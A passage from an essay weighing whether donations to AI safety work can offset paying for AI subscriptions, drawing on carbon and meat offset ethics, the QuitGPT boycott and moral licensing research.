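AI offsets could pass in the same way. If every consumer who pays OpenAI donated the same amount to AI safety work, the field would receive more than ten times its present income. It couldn't use that much money well at first, so each dollar would do less good. A rule of matching dollar for dollar might then fail, but everyone could still follow a rule of removing more danger than they add if they were willing to donate more. Chan and Crummett's definition also requires more than breaking even, so a one-to-one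 donation qualifies only if a dollar donated does more good than a dollar spent does harm.

### From a subscriber to an AI company

John and colleagues don't discuss AI, so this application of their proof is new. It needs a series that begins with a cheap subscription and ends with something a donation couldn't excuse, and the obvious candidate is running a frontier AI company. The table takes the earlier illustrative risk for a year on a $20 plan and scales it up in proportion to the money involved.

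| Act | Money involved | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a $20 monthly plan for a year | $240 | One in four million to one in 4,000 |
| Paying for a $200 monthly plan for a year | $2,400 | One in 400,000 to one in 400 |
| Buying $20 plans for 10,000 employees for a year | $2.4 million | 0.0025 to 2.5 |
| Making a large investment | $2.4 billion | 2.5 to 2,500 |
| Running a company that spends as much as OpenAI for a year | $84 billion | About 90 to 90,000 |

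The figures give only a rough sense of scale. A programmer on a $200 plan may cost the company money. The people who run a company decide what it builds, so they probably add more danger per dollar than their customers do.

The rows are far apart, but it is easy to fill in the cases between them. An employer can buy one subscription, then two, then three. If 10,000 people may each subscribe and donate $240, it is hard to see why one employer may not buy 10,000 subscriptions and donate $2.4 million, since the total payments and donations are the same. An investor who puts in $2.4 billion provides as much money as ten million subscribers.

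Someone who thinks a donation makes the first act in the series acceptable but not the last has to say where a donation stops being enough. That point could be where people gain control over what the company does. A subscriber has none, while Anthropic's founders have a great deal. But control also comes in degrees, since an investor can own a thousandth, a tenth, or half of a company's voting shares.

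The limit on the supply of useful offsets is clearer. An investor who matched a $2.4 billion investment with donations would more than double the money going to AI safety work this year, and a company matching OpenAI's spending would need to give about 45 times what the field now gets. Safety groups couldn't hire fast enough to use it. So in practice the price of an offset climbs steeply somewhere between the employer's scale and the investor's. These limits on budgets and staff are a good reason to doubt that a company could offset what it does by donating, but John and colleagues' principles concern any possible offset, including one that nobody can buy today.

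The remaining option is to accept that even a frontier AI company could offset its harm if it removed as much danger as it added. This is less shocking than the same claim about Marvin, whose donation saves strangers but leaves the family dead. A company that fully offset a danger to everyone would leave nobody at higher risk than before. No Extreme Offsets is not obviously true for a danger that threatens everybody, and the proof fails without it. The principle has more force against harms that fall on only some people.

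Deigan's rule against net additions to a harm sets no limit on the size of the harm. Deigan would condemn Marvin because the fires Marvin prevents are different harms from the one he causes.

If subscribers can defend their spending this way, so can AI companies. An executive could say that the company's safety research and lobbying remove more danger than its models create, and the subscriber could only object that the figures are wrong. Many people who fear AI find that defence outrageous when a company offers it. If they object because nobody may endanger the whole world and then compensate for it, their objection also applies to their own $20, though far more weakly. The executive might add that the company can't do its safety research without building powerful models. That would justify building the models rather than offset their danger, and a chatbot user who could donate without subscribing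 can't make the same argument.

### A small risk or a share in a large wrong

An OpenAI subscription is at the harmless end of the series when judged by how little risk it adds, but not when described as helping to fund everything the company does.

Suppose Marvin runs an excellent bakery and spends the profits on burning down houses. One customer's weekly loaf makes almost no difference to the number of fires. Still, most people would think that a customer who knows about the fires shouldn't shop there, even if the customer gives the price of a loaf to a fire-safety charity. The charity reduces the danger from fire, but the customer is still willingly supporting an arsonist.

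*Ethics Offsets* gives a more sympathetic case, in which a tourist wants to visit a dictatorship but fears that spending money there will prop up the regime. The tourist goes, but gives enough to opposition groups and to charities helping the regime's victims that the country's people would rather have the visit and the donation than neither. Alexander sees nothing wrong with this, even though the regime's crimes are grave and the tourist helps pay for them. The donation counts for more than the one from the baker's customer because it goes to people fighting the regime. By the same reasoning, a subscriber who thinks OpenAI is doing something terrible would do better to fund its opponents than to fund research that OpenAI might use to sell a better product.

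On another view, which Elson describes, adding too much to a common problem is wrong even if the addition harms nobody. He compares the atmosphere to a big bucket. Offsets work well on this view, because emitting a tonne and removing a tonne leaves the bucket as full as it was.

| What subscribing amounts to | Wrong without a donation? | Can a donation make it permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a risk too small to matter | No | It doesn't need to |
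| Adding a small risk without good reason | Yes | Yes for Elson, no for John and colleagues |
| Putting more than a fair share into a common danger | Yes | Yes, if it removes as much as the buyer added |
| Supporting people who are doing something gravely wrong | Yes | Probably not, though funding their opponents may help |

Which row is right depends partly on what the companies are doing. Someone who thinks OpenAI's managers have made an honest mistake about a hard question has little reason to see a subscription as complicity. They can treat it as a small risk, and most people would say a risk at the low end of the estimates needs no excuse. But if the managers are knowingly gambling with everyone's lives, as others may think, they are not so different from Marvin, and buying a subscription looks much more like buying his bread. Ladish, who called OpenAI's conduct reckless, is somewhere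 between these views.

Elson mentions a similar dilemma for carbon offsets, which seem to be either effective but unnecessary or necessary but ineffective, and then argues that there is a way out. The AI version is harder to escape. A subscriber wants an offset because they believe the company is doing something terrible, and that belief is also the best reason to doubt that an offset is enough. On John and colleagues' view, such a subscriber would be wrong to keep paying, but may still owe the donation if they do.

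## Offsetting compared with cancelling or giving elsewhere

Premise 5 is that the buyer has good reason to subscribe and offset instead of using the money differently. Barry and Cullity end their defence of carbon offsets with the choices facing someone who wants to do something polluting for fun. That person could do it and buy offsets, do it and give the same money to a better cause, or find a cleaner way to have fun and give away the savings. The table adapts these choices to someone with a $20 chatbot plan and $240 a year to donate.

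| Choice | Paid to the AI company each year | Donated each year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep and offset | $240 | $240 to AI safety work |
| Keep and give elsewhere | $240 | $240 to whichever cause does the most good |
| Cancel and give | $0 | $480 to whichever cause does the most good |

Barry and Cullity think that people who could have removed a serious risk they impose on others can't excuse themselves by saying they spent the money helping somebody else. That counts against keeping the subscription and giving elsewhere. But Barry and Cullity admit that offsetters still have to explain why they didn't choose the cleaner activity and give the money away.

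### Offsets and malaria charities

Carbon offsets are cheap, but they do little good for the price. Stefánsson considers an average American, who causes about 1,200 tonnes of emissions over a lifetime. At $5 a tonne, offsetting all of it costs $6,000, or about 20 cents a day. By Broome's estimates, this adds between six months and seven years of life in total, spread over billions of people. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the Malaria Consortium saves a life for every $3,000 to $5,000. The same $6,000 would save at least one child in expectation, and most children saved from malaria gain more than 57 years. Even if offsetting adds the full seven years, giving the money to the malaria charity adds at least eight times as many.

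Most serious offset sellers charge about $15 a tonne, which makes the comparison three times worse for offsets. But the comparison also depends on how much harm emissions do. Stefánsson mentions John Nolt's much higher estimate that an average American's emissions cause serious suffering or death for two people over the next thousand years. If Nolt is right, $6,000 of offsets does about as well as the malaria charity.

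Broome recommended offsetting even though he knew it was a poor way to do good. He distinguishes a general duty to improve the world, which he calls a duty of goodness, from duties of justice, which we owe to particular people. Not harming others is a duty of justice, and he thought offsetting fulfilled it. Someone who emits and gives the money to a malaria charity instead of offsetting does more good, but is still "acting unjustly by emitting greenhouse gas that harms people". Broome thinks morality doesn't normally permit injustice for the sake of a greater good.

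Stefánsson replies that a carbon offset doesn't fulfil this duty either, because it protects different people from the ones the emissions harm. If you break Abel's window, you have a duty to repair it, and mending Beatrice's bike doesn't fulfil that duty. The main reason left for offsetting is the duty of goodness, and giving to the malaria charity fulfils that duty better.

He also considers the reply that everyone who emits shares responsibility for the storms an offset prevents, so offsetters are partly preventing harm they helped cause. He answers that any given storm might have happened without one person's lifetime emissions, and that this weakens the person's duty to prevent it.

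Broome's argument works better for AI than for the carbon offsets he was defending, since a lower risk of extinction protects everyone, including Abel.

But another of Stefánsson's replies does carry over to AI. Even if an offset removes some expected harm from every person, the harm to each is so small that the duty to remove it is weak, and saving children outweighs it. In the earlier illustration, a year's subscription had at most a one in 4,000 chance of causing a death. Shared among eight billion people, that adds about three chances in 100 trillion to each person's risk. The same $240 given to a malaria charity saves between a twentieth and a twelfth of a life. It is hard to see how anyone could reasonably insist on removing that added risk when the money could do so much for a child with malaria.

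### The dispute among effective altruists

Effective altruists had a similar argument about meat offsets. In *Ethical offsetting is antithetical to EA*, Claire Zabel objects that the choice of what counts as an offset is arbitrary. Someone who buys milk from a badly treated cow could make up for it by helping that cow, cows in general, all farmed animals, or whoever a dollar helps most. People usually choose farmed animals, but she sees no principle behind that choice and thinks the money should go to another charity if it does more good.

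Zabel would object even if the offset went to the best charity. Much of the world's suffering, including malaria, isn't caused by anyone, so people who think mainly about their own harms will overlook it. They will also give according to what they buy instead of what they can afford. She accepts that offsetting is better than nothing, and worries that ignoring one's own harms could make people careless. Michael Dickens, who later priced AI offsets, reviewed her post before she published it. In his own post, he allows that offsetting may be "silly" and that people should just give to the most effective charity.

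Scott Alexander replied that offsetting neither supports nor conflicts with effective altruism. He had pledged 10% of his income to effective charities, and thought he could spend the other 90% on offsets as freely as on anything else. He had seen estimates that a vegetarian diet does no more good than a $5 to $50 donation to an animal charity, yet nobody calls vegetarians bad effective altruists.

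Alexander then asked what a critic would have an offsetter do. If the offsetter gave up both meat and the $5 offset, they would have a worse diet and could spend the $5 on ice cream. They could also buy the ice cream by dropping the offset and still eating meat, but they would feel some guilt and animals would suffer more. The critic could ask them to give the $5 to a better charity, but Alexander wondered why anyone would start with money that was already doing some good when the same person spends far more on clothes and games.

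Another commenter pointed out that Alexander and Zabel hardly disagree. Alexander was defending offsets people pay for out of their spending money, while Zabel was objecting to effective altruists who promote offsetting as a good use of charitable money. For an AI subscriber, it therefore matters where the $240 comes from. Giving MIRI money that would otherwise have gone on restaurants doesn't reduce donations to malaria charities, but taking it from a fixed donation budget leaves less for bed nets.

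### Buyers who already put AI safety first

This objection hardly matters for many of the people who consider an AI offset. They think AI safety is the most important cause, so they would send the $240 to the same place whether they called it an offset or a donation. Most of Zabel's case doesn't apply to them either, because the best charity and the matching charity are the same. A buyer may still face a conflict within the field if they think that advocacy for slower development is the best match for acceleration but that technical research does more good overall. They should probably fund the research, because reducing the danger matters more than matching the donation to the harm.

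The objection applies to buyers who rank another cause higher, and they can settle it without knowing how dangerous AI is. Suppose a buyer thinks $240 of AI safety work would exactly offset a $240 subscription, and that a malaria charity saves more lives per dollar. By those estimates, giving $240 to the malaria charity saves more lives than are lost because of the subscription. The buyer's only reason to prefer the offset is Broome's argument that the people at risk are owed protection from this particular danger, and that reason is weak because the risk to each person is so small.

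The same comparison is uncomfortable for people who put AI safety first. Anyone who thinks AI safety donations save more people alive today per dollar than malaria charities do must believe that a $240 donation prevents at least a twentieth of a death. If they also think each dollar spent takes a dollar of donations to offset, they must believe that a year's subscription causes at least a twentieth of a death. That is about 200 times the highest figure in the earlier illustration, and few people would run that risk for a chatbot. At the middle late-2026 price of 19 cents per dollar, the figure falls to about 1/110 of a death, which is still a lot. Buyers can avoid this conclusion if they put AI safety first for the sake of future generations, because then it needn't save more people alive today than malaria charities do.

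### What the buyer loses by cancelling

Cancelling and giving reduces the danger most, so Askell labelled it BEST, but the buyer loses the tool. The table compares a person who uses a $20 plan for holidays and recipes with a freelance programmer who relies on it for work. The amounts they would pay are invented, and the offset prices are the middle and high estimates for late 2026.

| Per year | Holiday planner | Programmer |
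|---|---|---|
| Most the person would pay for the tool | $260 | $1,000 |
| Price of the subscription | $240 | $240 |
| Benefit lost by cancelling | $20 | $760 |
| Donation that would undo the harm, middle estimate | $46 | $46 |
| Donation that would undo the harm, high estimate | $296 | $296 |

The holiday planner should cancel. The tool is worth only $20 more than it costs, and undoing the harm costs at least $46.

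Cancelling is an expensive way for the programmer to make the world safer. By the middle estimate, cancelling and donating the $240 saved reduces the danger as much as subscribing and donating $286. But the programmer who subscribes and donates $286 ends up $714 better off, counting the value of the tool. Alexander makes the same point about vegetarians, who he says give up a lot to achieve what a small donation could.

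The example assumes that donations work. Cancelling certainly keeps a customer's money from the company, but a donation may achieve nothing. If AI donations failed as often as carbon credits, the offset would cost six times as much. The programmer should still subscribe under the middle estimate, which would rise to $276, but should cancel under the high estimate, which would rise to almost $1,800.

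The loss from cancelling also depends on what the buyer would use instead. If a free or open model gave the programmer $700 of benefit, cancelling would lose the programmer only $60 of benefit, and the choice would be close. One person in *What would stop you from paying for an LLM*, a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, got by on free services. Using a company's chatbot for free may still help the company. OpenAI now sells advertising, and large user numbers impress investors, although each free user also uses computing power. Using an open model on someone else's servers avoids most of these effects.

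A subscriber could also switch to a cheaper plan. Moving from the $20 plan to OpenAI's $8 tier with advertising cuts the payment by 60%, and a light user might hardly notice the difference. Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* reports that OpenAI expected the $8 tier to help bring it 122 million consumer subscribers in 2026.

### Refusing to pay any AI company

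Some people think nobody should pay a frontier AI company, however useful the product. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion refused to pay for any chatbot, arguing that every company selling one was in an unsafe race, whatever it said about safety, and that paying would contribute to the race and reward it. They accepted a "minor reduction" in personal benefit as a result. That was easier to accept in 2024 than it would be now for someone who leaves a day's programming to an AI agent.

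In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of large language models, calls for a boycott of the whole industry. He says that the leading companies are knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent, and have no serious plan to control the risks. He quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and says the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

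Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely, but he fears pathogens designed with AI, wars that start with AI disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He thinks giving unreliable systems access to the internet makes all of these dangers worse. He would end the boycott if the companies reformed their practices, and he calls it a last resort because he no longer trusts the US government to act. When critics object that China would continue anyway, he replies that it is time to make a deal with China.

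Marcus wants enough customers to leave that the companies have to change, so the programmer's sums about whether $46 can undo the harm of one subscription don't address his complaint. Other critics of AI doubt that customers can force such a change. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, expects terrible harm from AI but argues that nobody can boycott it out of existence. In France, 150 public figures called for a boycott of generative AI over copyright, the environment and creative jobs. Clubic's *Boycotter l'IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) asks whether the boycott can work when so much AI is sold to businesses, and whether law and regulation would be better tools. The doubt about business sales applies more to Anthropic than to OpenAI, which depends much more on consumers.

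### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

The largest boycott so far, QuitGPT, has narrower aims than Marcus. It began after news that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc, a political group that supports Donald Trump. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, the organisers say, "We are not an anti-AI movement." They say they will stop when OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the tech industry's political groups, and when the company refuses to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control.

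In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, Rutger Bregman explains the choice of target by arguing that successful boycotts are narrow and easy. His example is the 1955 refusal to ride segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama, which targeted a single bus company for 381 days. The campaign against Facebook, which required people to abandon their photos and friends, failed. He says cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds and the alternatives are as good. A commenter on Laing's forum post, originally titled *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, objected that the version shared there relied on Montgomery alone and gave no evidence that the boycott had ended segregation. Laing conceded that "strong" went a bit far. The Montgomery boycott also wasn't easy, since people walked to work for over a year.

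QuitGPT's headline numbers have grown quickly. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* gave an early count of 17,000 pledges to cancel. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) reports that the campaign claimed 1.5 million people by 2 March, and Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026) reports that it claimed four million by June. These totals count people who "took action", which includes sharing a post on social media.

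The organisers estimate that just over 200,000 subscriptions were cancelled, a figure Psst.org did not verify. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February, and Mr Branding's *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026) calculates that it had been gaining about 433,000 a week. If the organisers are right, the cancellations equalled about three days of subscriber growth. They also claim to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI had no public share price, and the figure looks like the lost subscription fees multiplied by about 30.

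The best independent evidence comes from the research firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February, the day OpenAI announced a deal with the US military. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell 13%. On 2 March Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But ChatGPT's worldwide daily use rose 3% that day, and its mobile audience was still 60 times Claude's. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* reports that ChatGPT has since reached a billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February.

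The boycott may still have had some influence. According to the organisers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he had handled the military deal badly. There is less reason to think the boycott slowed AI down, since much of the money seems to have moved to Anthropic. Subscription revenue through the Claude app rose by at least a quarter on each of two consecutive days.

### Whether offsetting weakens a boycott

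A boycott works by reducing revenue and customer numbers, and a subscriber who donates to GovAI still adds to both. OpenAI and its investors don't see the donation, so they can't distinguish this subscriber from one who doesn't care. The subscriber also asks nothing of the company, whereas QuitGPT's supporters have said what would bring them back.

Financially, though, offsetting does more for AI safety than this boycott has. If 200,000 people cancel a plan that costs $20 a month, OpenAI loses $48 million a year, less than 0.1% of what it spends, and its rivals gain whatever those people pay them instead. If the same people kept their plans and donated an equal amount, AI safety work would receive an extra $48 million a year, about 2.6% of its 2026 funding.

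A boycott that won a concession could be worth far more than that. Most of QuitGPT's demands have little to do with acceleration, but one does. According to Bregman, OpenAI helped launch a $125 million political group that attacks politicians who try to regulate AI. A subscriber who donates to policy work while paying OpenAI is therefore helping to fund both sides. If a boycott got OpenAI's executives to stop funding the group, advocates for AI safety laws would face a much weaker opponent, and $48 million in donations might not achieve as much.

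Such a subscriber can both join QuitGPT and offset by cancelling ChatGPT, paying for Claude instead, and donating to AI safety work to offset the payments to Anthropic. Marcus wants a boycott of every frontier company, which does force a choice between boycotting and offsetting. While that boycott is small, one more cancellation adds hardly any pressure, and giving $240 to an underfunded safety project probably does more. If the boycott grew large enough for the companies to negotiate with it, people who kept paying would be helping the companies hold out, and only donations to the boycott itself could help offset that.

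## How offsetting changes what buyers and onlookers do

The calculations so far assume that offsetting doesn't change how much people use AI. But donating might make them more comfortable with the harm and lead them to buy more. Psychologists call this moral licensing, where people behave worse after doing something good than they otherwise would. A subscriber who gives $20 a month to GovAI might feel free to upgrade to a $200 plan. Onlookers may also conclude from the offset either that paying for AI does harm or that a small donation is enough to make up for it.

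The evidence on licensing comes from electricity customers and volunteers in psychology experiments, not from AI subscribers.

### Electricity customers who paid to offset

In 2007 the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric began offering to offset the emissions from its customers' electricity. Those who joined paid an extra quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour, about $1.35 a month on average, for projects such as protecting forests and capturing methane from landfills. In *Does Absolution Promote Sin?*, Harding and Rapson (2018) compared the bills of 748 households that joined with those of 13,449 that never did. They found that electricity use rose by 1% to 3% after a household joined, but they found no clear effect in the long run.

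The offset made electricity slightly more expensive, so price can't explain the rise. But these households had cut their use by about 4% in the six months before joining, so a 3% rise only returned them to roughly their earlier level. They may have been trying to save electricity and then found an easier way to deal with their guilt. Or they may have joined because they expected to use more, a possibility Harding and Rapson admit they can't rule out.

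In Memphis, Tennessee, customers could buy renewable electricity in blocks of 150 kilowatt-hours, at $4 a month per block. Jacobsen, Kotchen and Vandenbergh (2010), in *The Behavioral Response to Voluntary Provision of an Environmental Public Good*, studied the bills of all 910 households that took part and a large sample of those that didn't. On average, the buyers used no more electricity than before. The 45% who bought only one block, the minimum, used about 2.5% more, while those who bought several blocks did not increase their use.

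The extra use came to 30 kilowatt-hours a month, which cancelled a fifth of the benefit of one block. The finding is fairly weak, because if buying a block had no effect, chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. But it fits the idea that some people pay the minimum to feel they have done their part.

Neither programme came close to backfiring. In California, the offset charge rose with use, so it also covered the extra electricity. Even if only one in six credits had represented a real cut in emissions, as in the earlier review of carbon projects, the offsets would have removed about 17% of a household's emissions, while its use rose by 3% at most. A 3% rise in use would outweigh the offsets only if fewer than about 3% of the credits were real.

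### Licensing in the laboratory

*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares two explanations psychologists give for licensing. In the first, good deeds earn credit, like deposits in a bank, and people spend it on deeds they still recognise as bad. Xiao and colleagues liken this to buying carbon offsets before doing something that harms the environment. In the second, a good deed works as a credential that changes how the next act looks. For example, someone known for donating to MIRI might feel that nobody could take their $200 ChatGPT plan as a sign that they don't care about AI risk.

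The best-known experiment, by Monin and Miller in 2001, tested credentials. Participants first chose one of five applicants for a job. In some versions, the outstanding applicant was a woman or a Black man. Participants who saw those versions were then more willing to say that a different job suited a man or a white person. Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 932 Americans and found almost no effect for race and the opposite effect for gender.

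Combining many such studies at first suggested a modest effect. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) put it at 0.31 standard deviations, meaning that people who had done a good deed then behaved worse, on average, than people who hadn't, by about a third of the usual spread between people. But published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones, a sign of publication bias, which arises when studies that find no effect go unpublished. Harding and Rapson give an example from a related field, in which one of them helped a utility send 50,000 letters using psychological nudges to promote green electricity. The letters produced no sign-ups and three complaints, and the results were never published.

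In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott used two methods to correct the estimated effect for publication bias. One lowered it to 0.18. The other lowered it to −0.05, which would mean that good deeds very slightly encourage more good deeds.

In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) reran a random selection of published experiments online with two and a half times as many participants. Of the 25 findings they tested, 73% had originally shown licensing. In the reruns, 8% showed licensing, 72% showed no effect, and 20% showed the opposite effect, in which people who had done one good thing went on to do another. All of the opposite results concerned the environment or giving to charity, the areas most like an AI offset.

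The failures might have happened simply because nobody was watching the participants. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they found a licensing effect of 0.51 when someone openly observed the participants and essentially none when nobody did. They think people license themselves because, once others have seen them do good, they can behave slightly worse and still keep their reputation. However, the estimate for observed participants comes from only 11 results and 546 people, and plausible values range from zero to 0.79.

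If Rotella and colleagues are right, licensing is a greater danger for someone who announces an offset than for someone who donates quietly, but only if other people can also see the later behaviour. For example, a programmer might use a pledge to justify an expensive plan to colleagues who know about both, but would have no need to do so if the upgrade were private.

This evidence gives little reason to expect that most people who offset will use much more AI. Small average effects can still matter because AI plans come in large steps.

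### Moving from a $20 plan to a $200 plan

Suppose offsetting leads a buyer to upgrade from a $20 monthly plan to a $200 one. The table shows the net harm each month, where one unit is the expected harm from one subscription dollar. It covers three cases, in which a donated dollar removes one unit, a sixth of a unit (as if donations failed as often as carbon credits), or five units (close to the middle estimate for late 2026).

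| Plan and monthly donation | $1 donated removes 1 unit | Removes 1/6 unit | Removes 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 plan, no donation | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| $20 plan, $20 donation | 0 | 17 | −80 |
| $200 plan, $20 donation | 180 | 197 | 100 |
| $200 plan, $200 donation | 0 | 167 | −800 |

If the donation stays at $20, upgrading does more harm than keeping the original plan without an offset, even when donations work very well. Each donated dollar would have to remove more than nine units of harm for the upgrade to do less harm than the original plan. If the donation rises to $200, that threshold falls to 0.9 units per dollar. Raising the donation in step with the subscription price doesn't help much if donations mostly fail, since the buyer then does more than eight times the harm of someone who kept the cheaper plan and donated nothing.

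The table leaves out companies' losses on heavy users, and it assumes that the offset caused the upgrade. Many people upgrade because they have more work for the tool, and would have upgraded without donating.

If only a few buyers upgrade because of their offsets, the loss is modest. With one-to-one donations that stay fixed and remove one unit per dollar, one upgrade from the $20 plan to the $200 plan cancels the benefit of nine buyers' donations. A 3% rise in average spending, the largest rise Harding and Rapson found for electricity use, would mean that about one buyer in 300 had upgraded, which would cancel 3% of the total benefit.

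Buying more after offsetting can be a sensible choice. Harding and Rapson describe a household that feels bad about polluting and so uses less electricity than it would if it considered only the price. The offset replaces that discomfort with a fee. If the fee bothers the household less than the discomfort did, it makes sense for the household to use more.

Suppose a programmer would get $230 a month of extra value from the $200 plan, which costs $180 more than the $20 plan. Discomfort about AI risk, which the programmer would pay $60 a month to avoid, prevents the upgrade. With a fixed donation that removes the discomfort, upgrading brings a net gain of $50 a month. An offset of 19 cents per dollar adds about $34 to the cost of upgrading, so the programmer still upgrades but pays to undo the extra harm. A one-to-one offset adds $180, so the programmer keeps the $20 plan.

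Ladish and Dickens promised fixed sums that matched the plans they had at the time. A promise to donate a percentage of all AI spending would give the same amount at first, but the donation would increase if they upgraded.

### What meat offsets can teach

FarmKind, which raises money for charities that help farmed animals, already offers meat offsets through a calculator that turns a person's diet into a suggested donation. The calculator makes the offset easy to buy, but we can't tell from the amount raised whether its users eat more meat than they otherwise would. Someone who was about to become vegetarian might donate and keep eating chicken, while someone who never intended to change their diet might donate for the first time, and the records would list both as donors.

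Separating them would take an experiment. An animal charity could show the calculator to a random half of its website's visitors, ask the other half for an ordinary donation, and compare what the two groups gave and ate over the following months. An AI safety group could run the same test with subscribers and look at their AI bills, which are easier to check than memories of meals.

Some critics object to meat offsets even if offsets don't lead donors to eat more meat. Animal advocates want people to see eating meat as seriously wrong, and selling offsets may lead people to see it as a minor fault that a modest payment can make up for.

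### Whether an offset makes the harm look trivial

The same objection applies to AI, perhaps more strongly. Someone who says AI companies might kill everyone, and then offsets a year of ChatGPT for $1.48, gives listeners a good reason to think the warning isn't serious. Most people will see only the low price, even if it comes from a reasonable calculation of one customer's tiny share of the danger.

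Putting a price on a wrong can also make it feel like a service. Harding and Rapson cite a study of day-care centres that began fining parents for being late. More parents were then late, presumably because they felt they were paying for the extra time.

Sellers have an interest in encouraging this attitude. Spiekermann (2014) points out in *Buying low, flying high* that Land Rover sold new cars with the first 45,000 miles of emissions already offset, which made an especially polluting product easier to buy. An AI company could similarly promise a dollar to safety research for every premium subscription. Customers might feel better about paying even if the company would have funded the research anyway.

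Defenders of offsets can reply that most users would otherwise do nothing. About 30,000 of PG&E's roughly six million potential customers, or one in 200, joined its offset programme, although joining cost most households very little. Spiekermann cites an estimate that 1% to 2% of British consumers used carbon offsets. Most AI subscribers probably aren't choosing between offsetting and cancelling, since few are considering either.

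The strength of this reply depends on who takes up the offer and how well donations work. Suppose a one-to-one donation removes only a sixth of the harm of a subscription. Someone who would have subscribed anyway, and now also donates, reduces the harm of one subscription by a sixth. Someone who would have cancelled, but now subscribes and donates, adds five-sixths of the harm of a subscription. One person who would have cancelled therefore undoes the good done by five who would have subscribed without donating. If donations remove all the harm, offsetting is no worse than cancelling.

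That is a reason to suggest offsets to people who have already decided to keep their subscriptions, not to those about to cancel. For example, suggesting one might make sense for the programmer who relies on an AI agent for work, but would have made little sense for adekcz in 2024.

Offsets could also change what people think governments should do. Jacobsen and colleagues leave open whether buying green products makes people more or less likely to support mandatory environmental policy. For AI, the effect on support for regulation may matter more than any rebound in spending. A subscriber who donates $20 and then loses interest in AI regulation could do more harm than one who upgrades. Donating to a campaign for regulation might have the opposite effect, since the campaign will write to its donors about bills and ask them to contact their representatives.

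### A donation as a signal

Ladish hoped his pledge would help people coordinate. He compared a public offset to being vegan, which may not be the most effective way to help animals but shows others that someone cares enough to give something up. He said he would notice similar commitments and take them as a sign that the people making them cared about the risks from commercial incentives. People who see that others share their concern may be more willing to act together, for example by backing a law or joining a boycott that would be pointless for one person.

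A donation like this works as a signal only if people who don't care wouldn't bother to make it. A $240 donation meets that condition better than a $1.48 one. Publishing the donation also matters, because people can't coordinate around one they don't know about.

But a public offset is harder to interpret than veganism. A vegan gives up the product, while someone who offsets keeps it, so an onlooker sees a person who calls OpenAI reckless and pays it every month. Cancelling a subscription and saying why sends a clearer message. Ladish's pledge also doesn't seem to have started much coordination, since few people have followed it in more than three years. The idea might still work if a well-known organisation ran a public list of pledges, so that each new donor could see how many others had joined.

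John and colleagues argue that people who cause a particular harm ought to show that they oppose it, because this encourages others to treat the harm as bad instead of becoming complacent about it. They add that showing opposition can be a first step towards organising against the practice that causes the harm.

In the case of AI, this argument supports donating to safety work openly, and it gives a reason to prefer a group that campaigns against reckless development. Onlookers can hardly mistake a gift to PauseAI for approval of the AI race, whereas they might see a gift to technical research as support for the industry. The argument is much less useful for deciding how much to give. A subscriber could also signal opposition by writing to a legislator or speaking at a public meeting, and either might influence more people than publicizing a $240 donation.

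If Rotella and colleagues are right that being watched encourages moral licensing, publicizing an offset could make donors feel freer to spend more on AI. Pledging to donate a share of all AI spending reduces this risk, because it commits donors to give more if they upgrade.

### Whether people would still pay if the price rose

Spiekermann worries mainly about why people buy offsets. When he flew from London to Hamburg, his airline offered to offset the flight's emissions for £2.31. If everyone had to offset, buyers would use up the cheapest projects and the price would rise, perhaps beyond what today's buyers would pay.

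Spiekermann thinks buyers owe no more than the current low price of offsets, whereas Berkey thinks they should pay what offsets would cost if everyone bought them. Spiekermann imagines four neighbours who are overfishing a lake. Each can make up for their own catch by paying for measures that help fish to breed, which cost £100 if one neighbour buys them but £400 each if all four do. If only one neighbour pays, £100 fully makes up for their own fishing, and it would be odd to demand another £300 because the other three do nothing.

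Spiekermann is troubled that two people can buy the same cheap offset for different reasons. One will cause emissions only if they can offset them and will otherwise cut back, while the other will offset only while it is cheap. They behave alike until the price rises, when the first flies less and the second stops offsetting. Spiekermann can't observe people's motives, but he cites evidence that higher prices reduce demand for green energy and flight offsets, which suggests that many buyers are like the second person.

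AI offsets could become more expensive in the same way. On the earlier assumptions, offsetting a year of a $20 plan now costs about $7, but the price would rise as more people donated, towards the average of $148 and eventually past it.

Someone who values a chatbot at $20 a year more than it costs would still come out ahead after paying for a $7 offset, but not a $148 one. At the higher price, a subscriber who took the harm seriously would cancel, while one who mainly wanted a clear conscience at a low price would keep the chatbot and stop donating, so none of the harm would be offset.

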